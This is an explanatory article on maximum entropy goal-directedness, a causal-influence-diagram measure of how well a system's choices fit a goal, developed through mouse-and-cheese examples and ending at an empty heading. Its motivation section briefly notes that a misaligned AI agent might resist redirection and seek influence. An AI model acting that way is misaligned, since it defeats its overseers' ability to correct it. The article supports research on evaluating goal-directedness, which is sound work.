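# Maximum entropy goal-directedness in causal influence diagrams

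## The question MEG answers and the causal models it uses

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a system's choices fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing a goal. The system can be an animal, a person or a piece of software. Computing MEG requires knowing what the system observes, what options it has, how it chooses among them and what its choices bring about. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defined MEG and illustrated it with a mouse.

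A mouse starts at the centre of a small grid, and a block of cheese appears to its left or right with equal probability. Call the cheese's position S, the mouse's move D, and whether it gets the cheese T. The mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves. Suppose it always moves toward the cheese. Most people would readily call this mouse goal-directed, but it is harder to say how goal-directed it is, or how much less goal-directed it would be if it found the cheese only four times in five.

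### Goals as a way of predicting

MacDermott and colleagues took their approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the thing's constitution and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes.

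Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. He also saw the worry that the strategy works on everything. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett answered that the lectern's supposed beliefs give us no new predictive power, since we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit. In chess, by contrast, a position usually allows a great many legal moves, and assuming that the player wants to win can narrow them to perhaps half a dozen, even if we can't name the one the player will choose.

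As the chess case shows, a prediction can be partly successful, so the question of whether a system has a goal becomes a question of how much better one can predict it by supposing that it has one. Dennett wrote that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works once adopted is a matter of fact. MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a definition, in which a variable is goal-directed towards a utility function (a function that scores outcomes by how desirable they are) to the extent that one can predict the variable well by supposing that it optimises that function.

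MEG uses only part of Dennett's account. Dennett also thought that a thermostat and a person differ by degree, with "no magic moment" in between, but for him the degree depended on how richly a system is connected to the world. MEG doesn't measure that richness, so a very simple system can reach the highest score its few options allow.

### Why anyone wants the number, and where it came from

The main motive for measuring goal-directedness is concern about AI. In the introduction to their 2023 series of posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues compared a misaligned agent with an asteroid on course for Earth. The asteroid intends no harm and will not resist being redirected, whereas an agent with the wrong goals might resist, because gaining influence helps with so many goals. If much of the danger comes from goal-directedness, developers and regulators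 have a reason to track how goal-directed a system is, and MacDermott and colleagues hoped that a measure would be used in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The other motive is philosophical. The standard theory of agency defines it as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action explained by mental states such as goals, so it would be good to know when we are entitled to ascribe those states.

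The work came out of the Causal Incentives Working Group, which Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded in late 2020 to apply causal models to AI safety. In the third post of the 2023 series, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpreted agency as goal-directedness, argued that it comes in degrees along at least eight dimensions, and listed as an open question whether it could be measured in language models and in humans. MacDermott and colleagues presented MEG at an ICML 2024 workshop, "Next Generation of AI Safety", and the finished paper was a spotlight poster at NeurIPS in December 2024.

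### The mouse as a causal model

To compare the mouse with a prediction, one needs a precise account of its situation. A Bayesian network supplies one. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are random variables, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it). The product of these tables is the joint distribution of everything in the model:

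$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\prod_{i} P(V_i \mid \mathrm{Pa}_{V_i}).$$

For the mouse, an arrow runs from S to D because the mouse sees the cheese, and arrows run from both S and D to T because getting the cheese depends on where it is and which way the mouse went. The joint probability is therefore $P(S,D,T)=P(S)\,P(D\mid S)\,P(T\mid S,D)$. MacDermott and colleagues describe the move as towards the cheese or away from it. Writing it as left or right describes the same mouse and makes clear that its choice depends on what it sees. For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the probability that the cheese is on the right, the mouse goes right and it gets the cheese is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

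The network is a *causal* Bayesian network if its arrows stand for direct causal influence, which means that it also yields the right answers about interventions. An intervention, written do(X = x), forces a variable to take a value regardless of what would normally determine it. One computes its effect by deleting the forced variable's own table from the product and leaving all the others alone. If someone forces the mouse's move to be d, what remains is

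$$P(s,t\mid do(D=d))=P(s)\,P(t\mid s,d),$$

and any outcome in which the mouse moves some other way has probability zero.

Observing a decision and forcing it can give different probabilities for the outcome. If an observer sees the 80% mouse go right, the cheese is probably on the right, and the chance that the mouse gets it is 0.8. If the experimenter puts the mouse on the right-hand square, $P(D\mid S)$ no longer applies, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the chance falls to 0.5. The mouse's movement is evidence of where the cheese is only because the mouse was responding to it.

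MEG needs this causal reading because pursuing a goal means having a particular effect on the world. To judge how goal-directed the mouse is, one has to know what other mice would have achieved in its place.

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal Bayesian network whose variables are sorted into decisions, utilities (real-valued variables that record how good the outcome is for the agent) and chance variables, which are everything else. MacDermott and colleagues took this definition from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). Arrows into a decision, called information links, mark what the agent knows when it decides. Unlike the variables in an ordinary network, decisions have no probability tables, so the diagram describes the world without specifying how the agent behaves.

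A policy π specifies the probability of each action given what the agent has observed, so for the mouse it is a table $\pi(d\mid s)$. Adding a policy to the diagram gives a full joint distribution over its variables, and so an expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of total utility. MacDermott and colleagues score getting the cheese as +1 and missing it as −1. The mouse that never misses then has an expected utility of 1, the 80% mouse has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a mouse that picks each direction with equal probability whatever it sees (the uniform policy) has 0. If the information link from S to D is deleted, the mouse has to choose without observing S, and no policy can do better than 0.

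The same scheme also works for several decisions. In a second example, the mouse starts in the middle of a longer grid and knows neither its own position nor the cheese's. It smells which direction the cheese is in, moves, then smells and moves again. The diagram therefore has two decision nodes, and a policy must specify probabilities for both.

### Scoring a prediction

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. An event of probability p has a surprise of −log p, which is zero for a certainty and grows without limit as p shrinks, and entropy is the average surprise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair choice between two options has an entropy of −log ½, or 0.69 nats. For an 80/20 choice the sum is

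$$-0.8\log 0.8-0.2\log 0.2 = 0.179+0.322 = 0.50 \text{ nats}.$$

The entropy of a policy is the average entropy of the agent's decision given what it observed. The cheese appears on each side half the time, so the mouse that never misses also goes left half the time and right half the time. Someone who could see the mouse but not the cheese would think it chose at random, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but someone who could see both would have no uncertainty. The policy's entropy is therefore 0 for this mouse and 0.50 nats for the 80% mouse.

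Cross-entropy does the same job when the probabilities in the observer's head differ from the real ones. The mouse follows π, the observer predicts with some other policy q, and the cross-entropy is the observer's average surprise:

$$-\sum_{s}P(s)\sum_{d}\pi(d\mid s)\log q(d\mid s).$$

A lower cross-entropy means a better prediction. The negative of the cross-entropy is the predictive accuracy of q, the average log probability that q assigned to what the mouse did. The table shows the cross-entropy, in nats, of several predictions for two of the mice. The values 0.69, 0.50 and 0 come from MacDermott and colleagues' worked example, and the others follow from the formula.

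| Predicted chance that the mouse goes to the cheese | Mouse that succeeds 80% of the time | Mouse that always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 |

The best prediction for each mouse is its actual policy, which gives a cross-entropy equal to the policy's entropy. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, an observer who predicts a 99% success rate has a higher cross-entropy than one who predicts 50%. So predicting a fallible mouse from its goal also requires accounting for how often it fails.

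MEG is the improvement in predictive accuracy over uniform guessing when the observer's predictions q must follow from the goal. If any q were allowed, the best one would always be a copy of the mouse's own policy, and the score would measure how regular the mouse is, whether or not it has a goal. For example, a mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable but reaches the cheese only half the time. Predicting that it will go to the cheese with probability p is therefore no more accurate than uniform guessing, whatever the value of p, so its score for the goal of getting cheese is zero.

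### Adding a goal to the network

The procedure starts from a causal Bayesian network over the variables S, D and T, none of which is labelled as a decision or goal. The modeller picks D as the decision and T as the thing the mouse might care about, then adds a utility node that depends on T, which turns the network into a CID. The modeller also removes the table $P(D\mid S)$ from the model, and this table becomes the behaviour to predict from the hypothetical utility and the rest of the diagram.

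The new node is an unmeasured variable representing a mental state that the modeller hypothetically attributes to the mouse, in keeping with Dennett. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which looks for systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, and whose algorithm finds utilities among the variables already in the model. Work with CIDs also usually starts from a given objective. Everitt and colleagues, for example, consider an algorithm that chooses posts to show a user, with clicks as its utility, and ask whether an optimal policy would try to change the user's opinions. With MEG, the modeller instead starts from the behaviour and hypothesises an objective.

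The labels are guesses and can be wrong. Suppose a modeller instead labels S as the decision, on the hypothesis that the cheese's position is chosen so that the cheese gets eaten. The 80% mouse is equally likely to find the cheese on either side, so neither position serves this goal better. The hypothesis therefore predicts that both positions are equally likely, and the score is zero.

Dennett's lectern is a harder case for MEG. Suppose a modeller gives it a variable with the values "stay" and "leave" and a utility for staying. The prediction is then perfect and beats uniform guessing by 0.69 nats, the same as for the mouse that never misses. Dennett dismissed the lectern because everybody knew beforehand that it would stay, but MEG's baseline is uniform guessing regardless of prior knowledge. MEG excludes the lectern only if the modeller judges that it never had a second option. The 2023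 post required that an agent's choice could, in some sense, go either way, and it conceded that agency is relative to the variables in the model. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter comparison. He thought it worth ascribing a goal to an animal that seeks food in many different ways because a physiological description would not reveal what those ways have in common. MEG does not compare goal-based explanations with rivals of this kind.

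Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also infers a utility function from behaviour, and MEG borrows much of its mathematics from IRL. People use IRL to find out *which* goal a system is pursuing, whereas MEG measures *to what extent* the system can be seen as pursuing one. A mouse that always finds the cheese and a mouse that finds it 80% of the time have the same goal, but that goal predicts the first mouse's behaviour much better. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the opposite goal from one that always finds it, but the two are equally predictable.

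Some versions of IRL partly address MEG's question by fitting to the cheese a numerical weight that grows as the mouse becomes more reliable. But the weight has no finite value for a mouse that never misses, and for any other mouse it halves if we score the cheese at ±2 instead of ±1.

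## Maximum entropy policies as predictions of goal-seeking behaviour

We can predict an agent's behaviour from its goal only if we also assume how competently it pursues that goal. MacDermott and colleagues wanted suboptimal agents to be able to count as goal-directed, so for each goal they built a set of predictions covering every level of success that an agent with that goal could have.

Many policies can achieve the same expected utility. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time on either side has an expected utility of 0.6, but so does a mouse that always finds it on the right but only 60% of the time on the left. An observer who knows only the goal and the expected utility can't tell which of these policies to predict.

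### The most random policy at each level of success

In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy for such cases. When several probability distributions fit everything one knows, one should adopt the one with the highest entropy, because any other would express confidence that the known facts do not support. Here the known fact is the expected utility. The even-handed mouse has an entropy of 0.50 nats, the highest possible for a policy with an expected utility of 0.6, while the lopsided mouse has 0.34. So the prediction is 80% on each side. To predict the lopsided mouse instead, an observer would need some reason to think that it does better on the right, and knowing that it wants cheese does not provide one.

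The rule can also be defended as a way to limit risk. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proved that the maximum entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case surprise if an adversary may pick the true behaviour from everything consistent with the known averages. For example, predicting that the mouse is 80% reliable on each side gives an expected surprise of 0.50 nats for any mouse with an expected utility of 0.6. Predicting 95% on the right and 65% on the left gives only 0.42 nats if that guess is correct, but 0.83 if the mouse is flawless on the left and 60% reliable on the right.

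MacDermott and colleagues applied the principle at every level of success. They defined the attainable expected utilities as the values that at least one policy reaches,

$$\mathrm{att}(\mathcal U)=\{u\in\mathbb R : \mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U]=u \text{ for some policy } \pi\},$$

and the maximum entropy policy set as the most random policies at each of these values, gathered into one collection:

$$\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U}=\bigcup_{u\in \mathrm{att}(\mathcal U)}\ \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi:\ \mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U]=u} H(\pi).$$

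In the mouse example, a policy consists of two numbers, the probability of going to the cheese when it is on the left and the probability when it is on the right, so every policy is a point in a square. Policies with the same expected utility lie on a straight line across the square, and the most random policy on each line is the one where the two numbers are equal. The maximum entropy policy set is therefore the diagonal from the corner where the mouse always goes away from the cheese (expected utility −1), through the uniform policy at the centre (0), to the corner where it always reaches the cheese (+1). The policy of always turning right is at one of the other two corners, so it is not in the set.

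### The formula for one decision

When there is only one decision, a Lagrange multiplier yields the most random policy directly. The technique converts a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding each constraint to the objective with an unknown multiplier in front. Here the multiplier β goes with the expected utility, and a multiplier λ for each situation s ensures that the probabilities there add up to one:

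$$L=-\sum_s P(s)\sum_d \pi(d\mid s)\log\pi(d\mid s)+\beta\Big(\sum_s P(s)\sum_d\pi(d\mid s)\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]-u\Big)+\sum_s\lambda_s\Big(1-\sum_d\pi(d\mid s)\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(d\mid s)$ is zero:

$$-P(s)\big(\log\pi(d\mid s)+1\big)+\beta P(s)\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]-\lambda_s=0.$$

Dividing by P(s) and rearranging gives

$$\log\pi(d\mid s)=\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]-\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_s}{P(s)}\Big).$$

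The bracket is the same for every action in a given situation, so it only scales the probabilities to make them add up to one. What remains is

$$\pi(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d',s]\big)}.$$

Entropy is concave and the constraints are linear, so this point is a maximum. The resulting distribution is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with utility in place of negative energy.

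MacDermott and colleagues call β the rationality parameter. The odds of one action over another are $\exp(\beta\times\text{the gap in their expected utilities})$. For the mouse, the utility gap between getting the cheese and missing it is 2, so 80/20 odds require $e^{2\beta}=4$, which gives β = log 2, or about 0.69.

- At β = 0 the gap makes no difference, and the policy is uniform.
- With positive β, the policy favours better actions, more sharply as β grows.
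- With negative β, it favours worse ones, so β = −0.69 predicts a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time.
- At β = ∞ all the probability goes to the best action, and if several tie for best in a single decision they share it equally. At β = −∞ the same holds for the worst.

Expected utility increases with β unless all actions are equally good, so raising β from −∞ to ∞ produces every policy in the maximum entropy policy set, from the lowest possible expected utility to the highest.

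With two actions an agent can make only one kind of mistake, but with three the formula implies that mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. Suppose the actions have utilities 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 their probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, for an expected utility of 1.58. A common alternative model of a fallible agent is the ε-greedy policy, which picks at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action. To reach the same expected utility it needs ε = 0.42, and it then takes each of the two worse actions 14% of the time. Its entropy is 0.79 nats, against 0.83 for the Boltzmann policy. The maximum entropy principle therefore selects a particular model of error, and an agent whose mistakes don't depend on how much utility they lose won't fit it exactly.

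### Why the entropy has to be causal

If chance intervenes between an agent's decisions, or after them, there are several ways to measure how random the agent is, and they lead to different predictions. MEG uses causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues took over from the study of communication channels with feedback. It adds up the entropy of each decision given only what the agent observes when it decides:

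$$H_\pi(\mathbf D\parallel \mathrm{Pa}_{\mathbf D})=-\sum_{D\in\mathbf D}\mathbb E_\pi\big[\log\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)\big].$$

The double bar distinguishes causal entropy from ordinary conditional entropy, which would condition every decision on the entire history, including later events. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses this definition, explaining "causal" as conditioning each action on past states only.

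Consider an agent that can choose either a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 2 or 0 with equal chance. The reward reveals which action the agent took, so the ordinary conditional entropy of the action given the reward is zero, even if the agent chose by tossing a coin. It therefore can't measure how random the agent's choice was. One could instead use the joint entropy of the action and the reward, but this also counts the randomness of the gamble. It is highest when the three possible histories are equally likely, so maximising it means gambling two thirds of the time, even for an agent with no goal. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this contribution from the environment "bonus entropy".

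The problem affected an influential earlier model. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole histories and, to keep the calculation tractable, assumed that randomness in the environment has only a limited effect on behaviour. Their model weights each action by the expectation of the exponentiated reward, whereas the causal version exponentiates the expected reward. With β = 1, the gamble's weight in the 2008 model is

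$$\tfrac12 e^{2}+\tfrac12 e^{0}=4.19,$$

against $e^1=2.72$ for the safe action, so the gamble gets a probability of 0.61. At β = 3 this rises to 0.91. The causal version gives 0.5 at every β, because both actions have an expected utility of exactly 1. In this example 1 is the only attainable expected utility and the maximum entropy policy set contains only the uniform policy.

The error arises because the non-causal 2008 model treats the agent as if it could choose a lucky outcome, with only the logarithm of that outcome's probability added to its reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that can reach its goal by a long, certain path or by a shortcut that half the time ends in a penalty of 100 times the reward. They argue that if later rewards are discounted heavily enough, the 2008 model predicts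 the shortcut, although the safe path is always better on average. The causal and non-causal models agree when the environment is deterministic.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with the older approach on simulated games of pursuit and evasion. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own chance of failing to move and its own reward or penalty for sharing a square with each of the others. The models had to predict a sixth sequence of moves from five sequences of 40. Across six settings, the causal model consistently assigned higher probability to what the agents did. The agents were programs that planned optimally over varying time horizons, so the result bears on how each model handles chance, but not on how well either would describe a real animal such as a mouse.

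The causal version first rules out any dependence on the future, then maximises entropy. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) points out this restriction and argues that the justification Ziebart and colleagues gave is incomplete. The restriction is easy to defend for predicting decisions, though, because an agent can't act on the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet.

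### Sequences of decisions

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the current state $S_t$ at each step t and takes a decision $D_t$, and the state and decision together determine the probabilities of the next state. MacDermott and colleagues write an MDP as a CID in which the only parent of each decision $D_t$ is the state $S_t$, and each state has a utility $U_t$.

In an MDP, an action's value depends on what the agent will do later, and a fallible agent will not always do the best thing later. The solution is to work backwards from the last step, computing a "soft" value for each action:

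$$Q_{n}(d_n\mid s_n)=\mathbb E[U_n\mid d_n,s_n],$$

$$Q_{t}(d_t\mid s_t)=\mathbb E\Big[U_t+\frac1\beta\log\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{t+1}(d'\mid S_{t+1})\big)\ \Big|\ d_t,s_t\Big].$$

The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q_t(d_t\mid s_t))$, which is the one-decision formula with the soft value in place of the expected utility. Such a policy is soft-optimal. Replacing the log-sum-exp term with a maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy.

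The expectation conditions on the current state and action, as it does in Ziebart and colleagues' work and in Gleave and Toyer's. The formula in MacDermott and colleagues' paper conditions on the parents of the next decision instead, which must be a misprint, because the agent would then know the next state before it happens.

When β is positive, the log-sum-exp term equals the expected soft value of the agent's next choice plus 1/β times the entropy of that choice. A state therefore has a higher value if it offers better actions or more good ones.

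A two-step example, which follows from the recursion but does not appear in the paper, makes this concrete. Action A leads to a state where both available moves pay 1. Action B leads to a state where one move pays 1 and the other pays 0. (Utilities attach to states, so a move that pays 1 is one that leads to a state worth 1.) Take β = 1. After A, the agent gets 1 whatever it does, and its choice between the two moves has an entropy of 0.69, so the soft value is 1.69. After B, it picks the paying move with probability 0.73, and the entropy is 0.58, for a soft value of 1.31. The odds of A over B are $e^{1.69-1.31}=1.46$ to 1, so A gets a probability of 0.59. The general formula is

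$$P(A)=\frac{2e^{\beta}}{3e^{\beta}+1}.$$

| β | Probability of A | Probability of the paying move after B | Expected utility | Causal entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| ∞ | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |

As β grows, the probability of A tends to 2/3, even though a perfect agent could get 1 after choosing either A or B. There are three ways to get 1, two of them through A, and the most random optimal policy gives each a probability of 1/3. MacDermott and colleagues remark in their appendix that the most random way to achieve the maximum utility is to randomise uniformly among the best actions, which is true of a single decision but generally false of a sequence. Here, choosing A and B equally often and always taking the move that gets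 1 after B has a causal entropy of 1.04 nats, whereas choosing A two thirds of the time has 1.10. This error doesn't affect the theorem it appears under, because the limit of the soft-optimal policies is still the correct answer.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea of counting routes in 2008 with data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. A rival model gave each turn a probability that grew exponentially with the value of the best route after it, and ignored how many good routes there were. In the example above, it would give A and B equal probability at every β. The maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3% for the rival, a modest but statistically significant gain. The average log probability it gave to the drivers' routes was −6.85, against −7.91 for the rival. A road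 network involves almost no chance, so the flaw with gambles did not matter here. Both models learned the drivers' preferences from the data, so the comparison tests the form of the policy and does not show how well a goal fixed in advance would have predicted the routes.

Counting routes also makes the prediction depend on what the modeller counts as separate moves. Suppose the two moves after A differ only in which foot the agent starts with, and a modeller merges them into one. If the model allows different numbers of moves in different states, as a road network does, merging them lowers the probability of A at β = 1 from 0.59 to 0.42.

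### When the prediction is unique

MacDermott and colleagues proved that in an MDP there is exactly one maximum entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and that it is soft-optimal for some β, with ±∞ allowed. The attainable values form an unbroken interval from the worst to the best. Any value strictly inside it is reachable by a policy that gives every action some probability, and in that case a result of Ziebart's supplies the soft-optimal form. At the two ends some actions must have probability zero, which his result does not cover, and MacDermott and colleagues handled these as limits. (The policy is unique only as regards the states it can reach, since its choices elsewhere affect neither the utility nor the entropy.)

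Their proof describes expected utility as a linear function of the policy. In the two-step example, though, expected utility is 1 minus the product of two choice probabilities, that of choosing B and that of then making the wrong move. Expected utility becomes linear if one writes the policy as Ziebart and colleagues did, as a single distribution over the whole series of actions given the states the agent has seen so far.

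Outside MDPs, the maximum entropy policy may not be unique. For example, an agent might press a red or a blue button twice, getting 1 if the presses match and 0 otherwise, without remembering its first press when it makes the second. Two policies guarantee the full utility, always pressing red and always pressing blue. Both have zero entropy, so the maximum entropy policy set contains both. Choosing the first button at random and pressing it again would give higher entropy, but this requires memory. Ziebart and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring perfect recall, meaning that at later decisions the agent still observes everything it observed earlier, except what it no longer needs. MacDermott and colleagues' definition has no such requirement, which is why it refers to a set of policies at each level of utility.

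### Testing a goal instead of finding one

Most of this mathematics comes from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart (2010) developed in his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The modeller watches an expert drive, for example, picks some features of the behaviour, such as miles on the motorway and number of left turns, and records the expert's average for each. Many policies share these averages. If the expert's reward (the field's term for utility) is a weighted sum of the features, all these policies earn the same average reward, whatever the weights. The method chooses the one with the highest causal entropy.

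The derivation is the same as in the one-decision case, but with one multiplier for each feature instead of a single β. Gleave and Toyer explain that the multipliers can be read as the weights of a reward function, because the resulting policy is soft-optimal for the weighted sum of the features. An algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly computing the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, then raising the weight of every feature that the expert shows more of than the policy does. The result is a single policy and the linear reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour.

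MEG takes a utility function of any form, constrains only its expected value, and produces a policy for each attainable value. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese 95% of the time when it is on the right and 65% of the time when it is on the left. Overall, the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time and moves right 65% of the time. If the older method is given two features, getting the cheese and moving right, only the mouse's own policy matches both averages. The method therefore predicts the mouse perfectly, with a weight of 1.78 for the cheese and 1.16 for moving right. That works for imitating the mouse, but measuring how far the desire for cheese explains its behaviour requires a prediction that doesn't depend on its preference for the right. MEG's predictions all have the same success rate on both sides, and the best of them has a rate of 80%.

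*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), which searches for the task that best explains some demonstrations, used a single constraint of this kind before MEG. It constrains the agent's competence at a candidate task and takes the policy with the highest causal entropy.

Ziebart and colleagues' work also illustrates how a goal hypothesis can improve prediction. They simulated a mechanic working on a car that wouldn't start, with preferences that depended on the cost to the owner, the profit and the time. The mechanic could test or replace parts. A model that inferred these preferences predicted the mechanic's next action better than one based on how often the mechanic had taken each action, even when the frequency model had ten times as much data. Because the mechanic was simulated as a noisy optimiser of those three quantities, the experiment measures the advantage of a goal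 hypothesis when it is true.

Replacing the weighted features in the older method's formula with the utility function of interest would be simpler, but the prediction would then depend on the utility function's arbitrary units.

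## The score for a known utility function

MEG removes the dependence on units by comparing the agent with every policy in the maximum entropy policy set and keeping the best match. MacDermott and colleagues define the score of a policy π for a utility function U as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}\in\,\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U}}\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{D\in\mathbf D}\Big(\log\pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big].$$

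The first logarithm is the log probability that a model agent with this goal, at a particular level of success, would take the real agent's action, given what the real agent observed. The second is the log probability of that action under uniform guessing, since |dom(D)| is the number of options at decision D. Their difference is the advantage of the goal-based prediction over guessing, and the sum adds this difference over all the agent's decisions.

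The expectation is over what happens when the real agent acts, so a model policy has to predict well only in situations the real agent gets into, and common situations count for more than rare ones. Taking the maximum selects the level of success at which the goal predicts best, so there is no need to specify the agent's competence in advance. In a Markov decision process, the model policies are the soft-optimal policies, and only the rationality parameter β can be adjusted.

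### Scoring the two mice

The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Its policy is in the maximum entropy policy set, at β = log 2, so the best match is the policy itself. The predictive accuracy is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for uniform guessing, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. For the mouse that always reaches the cheese, the best match is at β = ∞. This policy predicts every move with certainty, so the accuracy is 0 and the score is 0.69 nats.

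MacDermott and colleagues make a small slip in labeling the best match 0.8, which in their notation should be an expected utility. The mouse's expected utility is 0.6, and 0.8 is its success rate. The maximum entropy policy with an expected utility of 0.8 reaches the cheese 90% of the time and would predict this mouse with an accuracy of −0.54. The score of 0.19 is still right, because they computed it from the correct β.

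MacDermott and colleagues also interpret the score as a measure of the evidence for the goal-directed policy over the random one. Suppose the 80% mouse gets the cheese in eight of ten trials. The cheese-seeking policy with β = log 2 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², and random choice gives it 0.5¹⁰. The ratio is 6.9, or e^(10 × 0.193), where 0.193 is the mouse's score. For the perfect mouse's ten successes, the ratio between its best-matching policy and random choice is 1,024.

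An observer who has only a record of behaviour, not the policy behind it, can replace the expectation with an average over the record. The resulting estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true score as the record grows, but it is biased upward, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. The average is unbiased for any one model policy, but the observer picks the best model policy after seeing the record, which favours policies that happen to fit it. With a single trial, the estimate for the 80% mouse is always 0.69, because whichever way the mouse goes, some β predicts that move with certainty. With ten trials, the estimate averages 0.25, against a true score of 0.19. The error is roughly 1/(2n) for n trials, so with a hundred trials it is only about 0.005.

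### Why the units drop out

A utility function that assigns +1 to cheese and −1 to no cheese expresses the same preference as one that assigns 100 and 0. Utility functions usually have meaning only up to a choice of scale and zero point, so a measure of goal-directedness should give the same value for U and for aU + b whenever a is not zero.

A policy has expected utility u under the first function exactly when it has expected utility au + b under the second. Grouping policies by expected utility therefore gives the same groups under both functions. The most random policies in each group are the same, so the two maximum entropy policy sets are the same. The score depends on the utility function only through this set, so the scores are equal. This proof doesn't need the formula for soft-optimal policies. It fails if a is zero, because every policy then has expected utility b under the second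 function and they all fall into one group.

For soft-optimal policies, rescaling the utility function changes the matching β. The 80% mouse matches β = 0.69 when the cheese is worth ±1, and β = 0.35 when it is worth ±2. The predicted odds depend only on β times the gap in utility, so *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), a paper on when to model choices in this way, concludes that choice data identify only the product of the two. An observer can't tell a clumsy mouse that cares a lot about the cheese from a careful one that cares little. MEG uses the best-fitting value of the product without separating the two factors.

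Using a utility function directly in the older method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, is equivalent to fixing β at 1. The predicted probability that the mouse goes to the cheese is then 0.88 with utilities of ±1 and 0.98 with ±2. The table shows the resulting predictive accuracy for both mice. MacDermott and colleagues report the values for the perfect mouse, −0.13 and −0.018, and the other values follow from the same formula.

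| Utility of getting or missing the cheese | Accuracy for the perfect mouse | Accuracy for the 80% mouse |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| ±1 | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| ±2 | −0.018 | −0.82 |
| ±10 | almost 0 | −4.00 |

Uniform guessing has an accuracy of −0.69 in every row. Doubling the utilities from ±1 to ±2 makes the perfect mouse look more goal-directed, but it makes the 80% mouse look worse than random, because the formula now treats each of its mistakes as very unlikely. With MEG the accuracy is 0 for the perfect mouse and −0.50 for the other in every row. (MacDermott and colleagues' own comparison runs the two mice together, since it sets the perfect mouse's −0.13 and −0.018 beside a MEG of 0.19, which belongs to the 80% mouse.)

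The score is invariant only to changes in the utility function's scale and zero point. At β = 1, the soft-optimal agent from the earlier example chooses among actions worth 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and it scores 0.27. If the best action is worth 10 instead of 2, the order of preference is the same, but the same behaviour scores 0.24, because an agent with these utilities should choose the other two actions almost equally often.

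In a sequence of decisions, b has to be a constant added to the total utility. Adding 1 to the utility of every step does not change the goal in the Markov decision processes that MacDermott and colleagues define, because these processes all last a fixed number of steps. If the agent could end the process early, the bonus for each step would change the goal by giving the agent a reason to keep going.

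### Seeking and avoiding score the same

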